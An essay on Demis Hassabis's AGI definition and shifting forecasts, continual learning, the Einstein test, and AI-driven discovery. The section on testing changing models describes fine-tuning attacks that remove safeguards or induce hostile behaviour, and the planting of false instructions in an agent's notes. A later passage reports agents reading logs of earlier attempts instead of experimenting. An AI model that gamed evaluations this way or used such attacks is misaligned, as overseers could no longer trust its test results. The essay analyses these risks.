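The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for real learning in 2025 by imagining saxophone lessons for a series of students. Each student gets one try, leaves at the first mistake and passes on written notes to the next. However good the notes become, nobody who has only read them will play well. Much expertise is similarly hard to write down. An experienced editor, for example, can't list everything she notices in a bad sentence. A model also has to read its notes into the context window every time it uses them. In the example above, reading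 250,000 words of notes on a job would take up roughly 110 GB every day, whereas knowledge in the weights takes up no extra room.

Dario Amodei took the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel, saying that pretraining and learning within the context might be enough for most of what people want. He saw longer contexts as an engineering problem. Progress since then has supported his case. Models have gone from failing at unfamiliar games to beating most people at them, and agents have reached tasks about a working week long, both without lasting changes to the weights. A model also needs to learn from practice less than a child learning the saxophone does, because it has already read most of what people have written about the job.

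Hassabis defines AGI by what a system can do, so it should not matter to him whether a system learns by changing its weights or by keeping excellent notes. By that standard, the workarounds look sufficient for facts, instructions and rules that a model can write down. They look weaker for judgement that takes months to develop, but there is hardly any direct evidence on this because few tests last long enough.

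### Testing a model that keeps changing

Continual learning would also make AI harder to test. Developers evaluate a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it, and the results apply to the weights they tested. If the weights change every night, a model that passed in January will be different by March. Hassabis told Stebbings that he would like a certificate for models, "almost like a 'kitemark'", so that companies could rely on the models' safeguards. He also says AGI has to keep learning, which could invalidate its certificate.

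A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had earlier removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. If a model learned from its users, they could try to remove its safeguards deliberately, and Betley's result suggests that they could also make it harmful by accident.

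An attacker can also plant a false instruction in notes that an agent will read later. People can find and delete a bad line in a file, but no one can yet reliably do the same with a fact spread over billions of weights. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the main weights fixed, confining what each user teaches to a small separate memory, and going back to an earlier version if a test fails. Every update would then need new tests, which might be practical once a week but not after every conversation.

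### What had changed by December

In May 2026, every part of Hassabis's complaint about memory was correct. Models kept too much in expensive context windows, their weights did not change with use, and the best models scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could work out in a few minutes.

Seven months later, the leading models could learn such a game more efficiently than most people if they kept a good record of their thinking. This was a large improvement in learning within a task. Lasting learning has improved much less, and an assistant still needs a written record to know the next day what it learned. Hope and the sparse memory method had shown promise in small models, and Sutton and Lin had both joined new companies to work on the problem, but the gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from better models and better records.

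## Producing original scientific ideas

Hassabis wants a system that can both learn an unfamiliar game and invent one worth learning. He sees the same gap in science between working on a question or hypothesis and finding a promising one in the first place. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses what AI still lacks as a scientist. Hassabis calls asking the right question "the hardest part of science" and says nobody fully understands how human experts do it.

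In the April 2026 Y Combinator interview, Hassabis guessed that AI was a couple of years away from solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. He thought it would be "another level harder" to write a new list of Millennium Prize Problems that top mathematicians considered worth a lifetime of study. OpenAI solved one of the existing Millennium Prize Problems within five months, and the Riemann proof followed in November. These solutions came sooner than Hassabis expected, but he may still be right about how hard it is to come up with such problems.

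### Move 37 and the invention of Go

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert commentators. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human professional playing it at about one in 10,000, but its search rated the move as strong, and AlphaGo won the game. Hassabis had been waiting for a moment like this before starting his science projects, and he says work on AlphaFold began practically the day the team got home from Seoul.

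AlphaGo's Move 37 was original, but people had already supplied the rules of Go and the definition of a win. A system asked to invent Go would get only a description of the kind of game to create. Hassabis suggests describing a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, and that can be played in an afternoon.

In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented games by recombining the rules of existing ones. It played each new game against itself and scored the game on qualities such as how long the winner stayed in doubt. One of these games, Yavalath, went on sale. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row but loses by making three in a row first. Ludi worked because Browne had found measurable signs of a good game. Nobody knows how to measure whether a game is as elegant as Go, and people might need decades of play to recognise one that is. Choosing a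 scientific question is similarly difficult because its value may take years to show.

Hassabis concedes that today's systems may not be missing anything, and that a creative enough person could use them to invent a game like Go. It would then be hard to say how much of the invention was the AI's.

### Two versions of the Einstein test

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that he had always used the ability to invent hypotheses as a benchmark for AGI. His Einstein test is a concrete version of this benchmark, but he has described the test in different ways.

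| Knowledge up to | Discovery to reproduce | Important ideas already available |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity | Experiments on the speed of light, Planck's idea that energy comes in packets |
| 1910 or 1911 | General relativity, 1915 | Special relativity, the geometry of space-time, Einstein's early work on gravity |

The 1901 version leaves out some of the evidence that Einstein had. His 1905 paper on light relied partly on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. The 1911 version already includes one of Einstein's best ideas, his 1907 realisation that a person in free fall does not feel any weight, which links gravity to acceleration. He still had to express gravity as the curvature of space-time, using mathematics he learned with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann. Since AI has improved so much at mathematics, the 1911 version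 may be easier.

Hassabis has also given different accounts of what passing the test would show. In February 2026 he said a system that derived general relativity would be AGI, The Asia Business Daily reported. In April he said only that AI would then be on the verge of inventing something truly new. He told Manyika he would want several inventions before he considered a system even a candidate for AGI, followed by an exhaustive search for flaws. This last standard fits his definition best, because a system could discover relativity and still forget by the next day everything it had learned. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he used the 1911 version again in October, when he shortened his forecast.

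### What a fair test needs

The test needs far more old text than anyone has prepared. Qwen3, a modern family of models, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books. Only 0.13% comes from a separate collection of scientific papers. Einstein and Planck published in German, so an English collection also misses much of the most important physics.

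In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) estimate that well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931 could be gathered, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model trained on text transcribed by conventional software gets only 30% of the performance that the same amount of computing would give with human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. If a model trained on such text failed the Einstein test, the cause might be too little good text rather than a lack of originality.

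*Lüshi-1840* (2026) cites research by Underwood and colleagues arguing that neither prompts nor extra training can remove knowledge of the last century from a modern model. Developers therefore have to train a new model from scratch on old texts, and even then modern facts leak in through library stamps, wrong dates and new introductions. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Talkie, the model that Levine and colleagues built, should contain no information from after 1930, but it can name the American president in 1936 and give facts about the United Nations.

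Training a model to answer questions can also introduce later ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's answers and acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues instead built their model's example answers from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of grammatical words. A test of whether a model could come up with relativity would need to be at least this strict, since a single footnote saying that light has the same speed for every observer would reveal a central part of the theory.

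The prompt can give away even more. Panchekha, a researcher who tried to design a clean test of rediscovery, argues that scientists working before special relativity could not have written a comprehensible prompt that led to it. A request to explain a particular experiment already supplies the question, and Hassabis considers finding the question the hardest part. A fairer test would give the system a library, an open-ended instruction and the results of any experiment it asked for that was possible at the time. It would also limit the number of answers, because if a system wrote 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out the one that resembled relativity, the physicist would have done much of the work.

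For general relativity, judges could check the system's predictions. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The full theory gives about twice that. It also explains why Mercury's orbit slowly rotates more than Newton's theory predicts:

extra rotation per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the total is 43 arcseconds per century, which matched a discrepancy astronomers had known about for decades.

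Special relativity is harder to mark because a rival theory fitted the same data. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling along two perpendicular arms. Physicists believed that light moved through an invisible substance called the ether. If the Earth moved through the ether at speed v, the round trip along an arm of length L would take

- (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) in the direction of motion
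- (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) at right angles to it.

Michelson and Morley found no such difference. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shorten in the direction of travel. If the first arm shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times become equal. Einstein derived the same factor from two general principles, without needing an ether. A program that checked only the numbers would pass both theories, so judges would have to decide which explanation was better.

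### Models trained only on old text

Several groups trained historical models in 2025 and 2026. The sizes in the table come from the papers already mentioned, *GPT-1905*, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a Polish historical model. The last column gives Luo and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Tokens of text | Score |
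|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | – |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, but the low scores suggest that these models are much too weak for the Einstein test. Talkie is the strongest historical model in the table, but it can't take either version of the test because relativity was well known by 1930. Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question but don't report trying to answer it. They did test whether historical models could learn Python, a modern programming language, from a few examples. In the best case they describe, a model turned a program for encoding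 a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

GPT-1900 comes closest to an attempt at the test. Its maker, Michael Hla, used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for evidence such as the photoelectric effect. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that one version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation and that a later one did better. The task is much easier than Einstein's, because the prompt supplies the crucial observations and makes clear that the old theory has a problem.

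Testing models in invented worlds avoids the shortage of old text. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, puts agents into simulations with hidden rules for them to discover. No book contains those rules, so a modern model can take the test. But in early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. In such tests, the agent also knows that there is a rule to find, which scientists seldom know in advance.

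### Can language models make the leap?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that scaling up language models will not be enough to produce original scientific ideas. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is concluding that the street is wet from knowing that it rained and that rain makes streets wet. Induction is inferring that rule from seeing wet streets after every shower. Abduction is reasoning to a possible explanation, such as guessing from a wet street that it rained. Zahavy thinks AI is good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but that language models cannot make the abductive jump to a theory like general relativity. Einstein had too little data to find the theory by induction, and he could not deduce its starting assumptions. Zahavy suggests that accurate world models might supply what is missing by simulating situations,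 much as Einstein imagined a falling person.

The autumn's proofs do not refute this argument, because Zahavy had already conceded that AI could do the deductive work. But language models do make simple abductive guesses. A coding agent that infers from an error message that a file may be missing is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. The dispute is therefore only about whether AI can reach explanations that require a concept nobody has written about.

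### How original are the mathematical results?

Proving a theorem often requires original ideas even when someone else posed the question. An agent that divides a proof into lemmas has to guess which intermediate statements are true and useful before it can prove them. A counterexample can also be a new mathematical object. The original problem provides a clear test of these ideas, since a lemma is useful if it helps with the proof, but someone choosing the next great problem has no such test.

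VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Even First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished, tested AI on questions that people had chosen. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to have solved six of the ten.

Computers have long been able to produce conjectures. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated so many about networks that it needed rules for discarding the dull ones, and Erdős was among the mathematicians who worked on the rest. In 2021 DeepMind researchers, including Hassabis, trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from several others. Its success showed that the properties were related, and further analysis showed which ones mattered. Mathematicians then formulated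 a conjecture themselves, found that their first version was false, and proved a corrected one.

In February 2026, a language model proposed a new and correct conjecture in physics. Physicists had calculated how certain gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, interact in groups of up to six. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their long expressions and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model proved the formula, and the physicists checked the result by hand. However, people had chosen the subject and calculated the cases that revealed the pattern.

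VentureBeat also lists two proposals from November that are more ambitious and closer to the kind of theory Hassabis wants. One is a framework for a quantum theory of gravity, and the other is a way of defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid. But checking the mathematics of a theory of gravity would not show that it describes nature, and experiments on quantum gravity are extremely difficult.

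### Hypotheses in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist, announced in February 2025, turns a research goal into a ranked list of hypotheses. Agents based on Gemini propose ideas, criticise them and compare them in pairs. The winners gain rating points, as in chess, and other agents revise the best ideas. The ratings come from a model's judgments rather than experiments, so researchers still have to test the ideas in a laboratory.

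Co-Scientist's most famous success concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had shown experimentally how the DNA does this but had not yet published the result. When they asked Co-Scientist, it ranked the same explanation first, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to enter different bacteria. But Co-Scientist had access to the team's 2023 paper, which reported that this DNA takes tails from viruses, so the remaining step was smaller than it first seemed.

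Gary Peltz at Stanford used the system to look for treatments for liver scarring. It suggested three types of drug, and two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue. Peltz also chose two targets himself, and neither worked. This result is better evidence of a useful new hypothesis, though it involves only a handful of drugs and no patients. Hassabis knew of Co-Scientist's results when he said in April 2026 that he had not yet seen a "massive discovery" by AI.

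Successful examples don't show how often AI's ideas work. Chenglei Si and colleagues made a fairer comparison in language processing research. In 2024, expert reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The team then randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers saw the finished projects, scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why sounding original is weak evidence that an idea is good.

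Better models have also helped outside mathematics and the natural sciences. In September 2026, the historian Breen (2026) predicted in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that historians working with GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 would make many advances. But he found that models do best when experts have already identified a problem and its solution can be clearly proved or disproved.

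### Is the standard too high?

Almost everyone would fail the Einstein test, including most professional physicists of 1905. A machine could therefore fail it and still be as intelligent as any of them. Hassabis replies with his usual comparison to the brain, saying that nobody can be sure a system is fully general until it matches everything the brain has shown it can do. His argument is a good reason to be impressed by a pass, but it doesn't make one failure proof that a machine falls short of human ability.

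Suppose 1,000 physicists each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering relativity. Any one of them would almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. A test of a machine with the same ability should therefore allow a comparable number of attempts. Running 1,000 copies is easy, though their ideas would probably be more alike than those of 1,000 people. Einstein also had years to work, friends to argue with and other physicists' papers to read, so a fair test should give the machine similar help.

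A lower standard is whether AI can pose the sort of question that ordinary researchers pose every week. The useless tests that models designed for METR in November are more damaging evidence than a failure to discover relativity would be, because designing such tests is part of METR's normal work.

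## What the gaps imply for a 2030 date

Hassabis expects AI to close all of these gaps within a few years, including the gap in original ideas. This forecast is bolder than it sounds, because his definition of AGI excludes a system that can prove famous theorems but cannot learn from last week's work.

### Hassabis's forecasts since January 2025

News reports in October 2026 said Hassabis's forecast for AGI keeps getting shorter. 程 writes that he long said at least five to ten years, came down to three to five early in 2026, and has now reached two to three. His own statements don't show such a steady decline. In January 2025, he told Kantrowitz that AI could not invent hypotheses, then called AGI "probably three to five years away" in the same interview. In the EA Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a listener finds this estimate remarkable because it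 came straight after that admission. A month later in Paris, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. In Davos in January 2026, he said he was still on "the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript of his debate with Dario Amodei.

The "five to ten years" that journalists often quote comes from a March 2025 briefing in London, reported in *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025). Hassabis said that many of the missing capabilities would appear over that period and that "we'll start moving towards" AGI. His claim is weaker than a prediction of AGI by 2035, and much weaker than the headline.

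Hassabis seems to have given two different dates for AGI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, quotes him as saying "maybe in the next five to eight years", while Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* quotes "maybe within the next five years". *The Future of AI* (2026), a transcript and summary of his July lecture in London with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, gives his estimate as "around 2030", with a 50% chance of AGI by then.

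| When | What he said | Dates this implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 | EA Forum post |
| February 2025 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| March 2025 | Moving towards AGI over five to ten years | 2030–2035 or later | Burleigh |
| January 2026 | Same timeline as in Paris | Even odds by the end of 2030 | World Economic Forum |
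| February 2026 | Five to eight years, or within five | 2031–2034, or by 2031 | Panda, Outlook Business |
| April 2026 | "A very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | Around four or five years, 50% by 2030 | 2030–2031 | *The Future of AI* |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

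The October and May ranges overlap in 2029, and the middle of the October range is a little over a year earlier. This is a real change, but smaller than the drop from "five to ten" to "two to three" suggests. When Harry Stebbings asked Hassabis in April whether AGI was closer than he had thought, Hassabis said "Not really", explaining that he and Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years, and that they were "pretty much on track". October was the first time in 2026 that his whole range fell before 2030.

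The forecasts are also hard to compare because they take different forms. A very good chance by April 2031 fits poorly with an even chance by the end of 2030, since the dates are only four months apart. If AGI arrived in 2033, "2030, plus or minus a year" would be wrong, but a 50% chance by 2030 could still have been a good estimate. Transcripts and news reports add errors. The automatic Stanford transcript prints the May forecast as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) gives it as three to five years, plus or minus one.

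### From separate gaps to one date

Because Hassabis's AGI needs every ability, the last gap to close sets the date. Suppose four gaps remain: physical understanding, long-term planning, lasting learning and original ideas. Suppose also that each has a constant chance of closing, about 29% in any year in which it is still open. The chance that a given gap has closed after t years is then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/2)

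which reaches 50% after two years. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all four have closed is F(t)⁴. After two years that is only 6%. For even odds that all four have closed, each one needs an 84% chance, and that takes about 5.3 years.

If a single advance closes all four gaps, the median wait stays at two years. The table shows the cases in between.

| Independent advances needed | Median wait for the last one |
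|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 4.6 years |
| 4 | 5.3 years |

The two-year figure is an example, but the ratios between the rows hold for any starting figure. They can also be used to work back from a forecast to the time allowed for each gap. In May 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in about four years. If there are four independent gaps, the median time to close each one would have to be 18 months. The middle of his October range is two and a half years away, which would cut that median to 11 months. Someone who thinks the gaps are separate and hard should find that very optimistic.

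Real gaps will not be equally hard to close. If three of them had a median of one year and the fourth had a median of five, the median time to close all four would be about 5.5 years. Closing the three easier ones tomorrow would shorten that by only about six months. Rapid progress on most of the list can therefore leave the date almost unchanged. For example, a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not help much if nobody knows how to make a model choose good research questions.

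Hassabis's estimate of "one or two" breakthroughs corresponds to the first two rows of the table and depends on the gaps overlapping. The record since May partly supports him. Mathematical proof, work on long software tasks and learning within a game all improved, presumably because better pretraining and more reinforcement learning help with all three. But lasting learning and judgement about what to work on improved much less, and if all the gaps shared a single cause, these two should have improved along with the rest. Two or three separate advances fit this record better than one or four. The evidence is thin, though, especially for physical understanding, where many of the tests used older models.

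### Breakthroughs or engineering

A constant yearly chance suits breakthroughs, because researchers may learn little from years of failed attempts about how close they are to a solution. Engineering is more predictable. If each of the four gaps were instead an engineering project that takes two years on average, with a standard deviation of six months, the median time to finish all four would be 2.5 years. That is less than half the 5.3 years for four independent breakthroughs, even though the median for a single gap is two years in both cases.

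Hassabis considers the two possibilities about equally likely, and in July he still said "the jury's out". On the podcast transcribed in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, he says DeepMind puts about half of its research effort into scaling and half into innovation.

An equal weighting of the two cases, four engineering projects or four independent breakthroughs, gives a median wait of about 2.9 years and a 27% chance of waiting more than five. Counting from October 2026, the median falls in September 2029, inside Hassabis's latest range. This agreement doesn't support his forecast, because the two-year figure was invented. But the calculation shows that a forecaster could sincerely say "two to three years" without mentioning that they also see a substantial chance of a much longer wait.

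If engineering is enough, AGI should get about a year closer every year, but if it depends on breakthroughs that arrive at random, it could still be forecast as two to three years away in 2028. Predictions of AI have often receded like this. Hassabis's date had barely moved in 16 years, which is a point in his favour, although the forecast can't be fully tested until that date arrives.

### AI that speeds up AI research

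All of these waits would shrink if AI made the research faster. In Davos, Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build better models, which then do the same. He thought models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Hassabis was more cautious and said it "remains to be seen" whether the loop could close without a human in it. In May he told Axios that the labs had "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers more productive. OpenAI's automated research intern, announced in September, goes further, but people still choose what it works on.

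How much this helps depends on the parts that AI cannot speed up. Suppose coding and analysis take 60% of the time needed to close a gap, and training runs and experiments take the other 40%. If AI does the first part five times as fast, the whole job takes

0.6/5 + 0.4 = 0.52

of the original time. The median of 5.3 years for four independent gaps would fall to about 2.8. Even instant coding and analysis could not bring it below 2.1 years.

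Both men mention such limits. Amodei named chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. Hassabis told Stebbings that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, partly because a new idea has to work at a reasonable scale before anyone can trust it in the main system. In Davos he added that testing a prediction about a chemical compound may require an experiment.

AI will also speed up work on some gaps more than others. A research agent can test a new training method on a small model in hours, but tests of robots, lasting learning and scientific taste take much longer. AI may therefore help least with the gaps that take longest to close, which determine the date.

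Hassabis seems to share this doubt. In June, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), he said that models improving themselves through text and code alone would not reach AGI, because intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world. A month later, in the lecture with Hall, he allowed that self-improvement could bring the date forward. These views are compatible if researchers, whether human or AI, use the time saved on code to improve AI's understanding of the physical world.

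### Two trends that have sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmarks, is the broadest measure of progress. Its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. The five-point gain took about two months, compared with about four at the earlier rate. A single jump between two models is weak evidence of a faster trend, but it does not suggest a slowdown.

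The index can't give a date for AGI, because no score on it corresponds to AGI. It gives each model one number, estimated from existing benchmarks, and researchers have built few good tests of lasting learning or of choosing questions. Scores could keep rising 14 points a year with no progress on either. The index also did not predict Fable 5.2's weak results in the simulated vending business and in Epoch AI's own work.

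A second trend comes from pretraining. On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well its base models predict company code they haven't seen. The usual measure is the loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 25% the loss is 1.39, and if p is 50% it is 0.69, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

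This is surprising because lower losses normally get harder to achieve. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times as much computing reduced the loss by only about 11%. A sudden acceleration suggests that OpenAI found better methods as well as adding computing power. The company thinks AI could conceivably bring many further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Hassabis shortened his forecast in October, before he could have read this post, but he may have seen something similar at Google. The post is some of the best public evidence that the shorter forecast is reasonable.

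Even so, the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which need no long-term plan or original idea. If one token in 10,000 depends on such an ability, and a new model raises the probability it gives to that token from 1% to 90%, the ability has improved enormously but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. A large fall in the loss can also come from thousands of small improvements in style and syntax. And the finished model's weights stay fixed during use, however low the loss gets.

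### Other forecasts and what they count as AGI

Shane Legg, who made the 2010 prediction with Hassabis, gives an earlier date for an easier target. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%. Minimal AGI is his term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match the achievements of exceptional people, to come later. Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, so the two founders may disagree much less than their dates suggest.

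The table compares several forecasts and what each requires. Kanchwala reports Amodei's forecast, and Burleigh reports one by Robin Li, who heads the Chinese technology company Baidu. The last row comes from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | What people can typically do |
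| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | Two to three years | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | Every human cognitive capability |
| Robin Li | 2024 | More than ten years | As competent as people |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2047 | Every task done better and more cheaply than by workers |

Because Amodei's test includes the word "almost", a system that could not form lasting memories might still pass it if most tasks fit into its context window, but it would fail Hassabis's. Kanchwala rightly adds that agreement on a number does not prove it correct.

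The survey's answers depended heavily on wording. Respondents to Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance for 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer. The survey is also three years old, and AI has since done many things that researchers expected to take longer.

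The detailed conditions on forecasting sites are useful only if readers check them. Metaculus's best-known question on general AI requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so a delay in robotics would push back the date even if AI could already do every office job. Metaculus forecasters also expected the Riemann proof much later than it came, which is a reason to be cautious about their dates in general.

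AI may already satisfy some people's definitions of AGI. Benjamin Larsen, who leads AI safety work at the World Economic Forum, says its expert council on AGI defines it as performing tasks that need human-like cognitive functions "in a range of digital settings". He thinks some systems can already do this to some extent, and suggests seeing AGI as "a jagged form of intelligence". Hassabis, however, treats jaggedness as the sign that AGI has not arrived. 程 jokes that AGI had already come "next door" in September, apparently a dig at OpenAI. Because this dispute is about definitions, testing the models more carefully could not settle it.

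In December 2025 Yann LeCun argued on X that there is no general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and LeCun then called their disagreement largely one of vocabulary. They also disagree about substance. LeCun thinks language models cannot lead to human-level AI because they do not learn to predict and plan in the physical world. In January 2025 he expected a new kind of architecture to replace them within three to five years. If he is right, the gaps share a cause in the design of today's models. They would then stay open until someone replaced that design, and might close in quick succession afterwards.

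Gary Marcus has doubted for years that neural networks alone can become reliable, and wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do no more than seven of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check, which AI now does on a large scale. Others, such as making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, match Hassabis's idea of originality. Marcus's criticism has held up better for reliability than for mathematics, though even in mathematics, using Lean to check AI's proofs resembles the combination he recommends.

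Wendy Hall told Hassabis on stage that she did not accept his date, but she concluded that if he turned out to be right, the world had four years to agree on how to govern AI.

### Reasons to discount his dates

At Stanford, Hassabis said some of his peers were "way too certain" about the future, and he suspected some of them had ulterior motives, such as raising money. Readers can apply the same caution to him, since Google sells AI and Isomorphic Labs, which he still runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. That article treats Isomorphic's progress as part of the basis for his new forecast. But better drug design comes from specialised systems, so it is weak evidence that general ones are near.

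He also wants people to act, and an early date makes that appeal more effective. In July, TechRadar reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* that he spoke of a "precious window before AGI arrives". In May he had told Axios that he chose some of his terms to provoke.

On the other hand, his dates have usually been later than Amodei's, and he says he would have preferred a slower route. He told the Stanford audience that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived perhaps ten years later. In the meantime, specialised systems like AlphaFold could have brought many of the benefits. He blames competition for the faster path, because any laboratory that takes longer to make a model safe gives an advantage to one that does not.

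Outsiders most need to know Hassabis's reasons, but the October reports give few. In May he had pointed to agents and tool use, and said that several things he had expected later were coming together. In October he said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Kanchwala, but he had not declared the gaps closed. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports from the same interview that he thinks AGI will differ from today's models in reasoning consistently and offering original ideas. The early solution of a Millennium Prize Problem in September was a good reason to expect faster progress, but a weaker reason to expect AI to overcome its weaknesses by 2029.

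### What could happen before AGI

The date of AGI in Hassabis's sense depends on an AI system's weakest abilities, but AI's effects on the world often depend on its strongest. If a model finds security flaws better than any person, a criminal can use it to do great damage even if it keeps no memory between sessions, because the criminal can restart it with better notes. Companies can automate the parts of a job that AI does well and leave the rest to people, so jobs may change long before a single system can do everything a person can.

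In his interview with Semafor, as summarised by The AI Corner, Hassabis said that biological and nuclear risks would come before AGI. He called Anthropic's Mythos "a good warning shot" because its abilities caught companies and governments unprepared, and he described the next year of agents as "a practice run". In the July lecture, according to The AI Corner's summary, he imagined an agent without proper safeguards losing a bank a billion dollars in a day. He thought banks would therefore demand guarantees before using agents widely, so market pressure could lead to some safety measures sooner than the law does. Those guarantees would protect the banks' own money but do little about a stolen model or one that someone uses to attack other people.

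AI research is the most important case, because a jagged system might automate it. Most of the work is programming, mathematics and experiments with measurable results, where AI is already strong. People could keep choosing the questions and judging the ideas while AI did the rest much faster. Progress could then be very rapid even if the systems still failed the Einstein test. Hassabis said at Stanford that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast. If AI research speeds up first, part of that change could begin before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

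This makes the forecast a poor deadline for preparation. Kanchwala cites a report that Hassabis warned a Dublin summit in October 2026 of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise their standards. That same month, he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. The two-year period ends in October 2028, just as his range for AGI begins. By his account, governments that wait for AGI before writing rules would probably be too late to prevent the incident.
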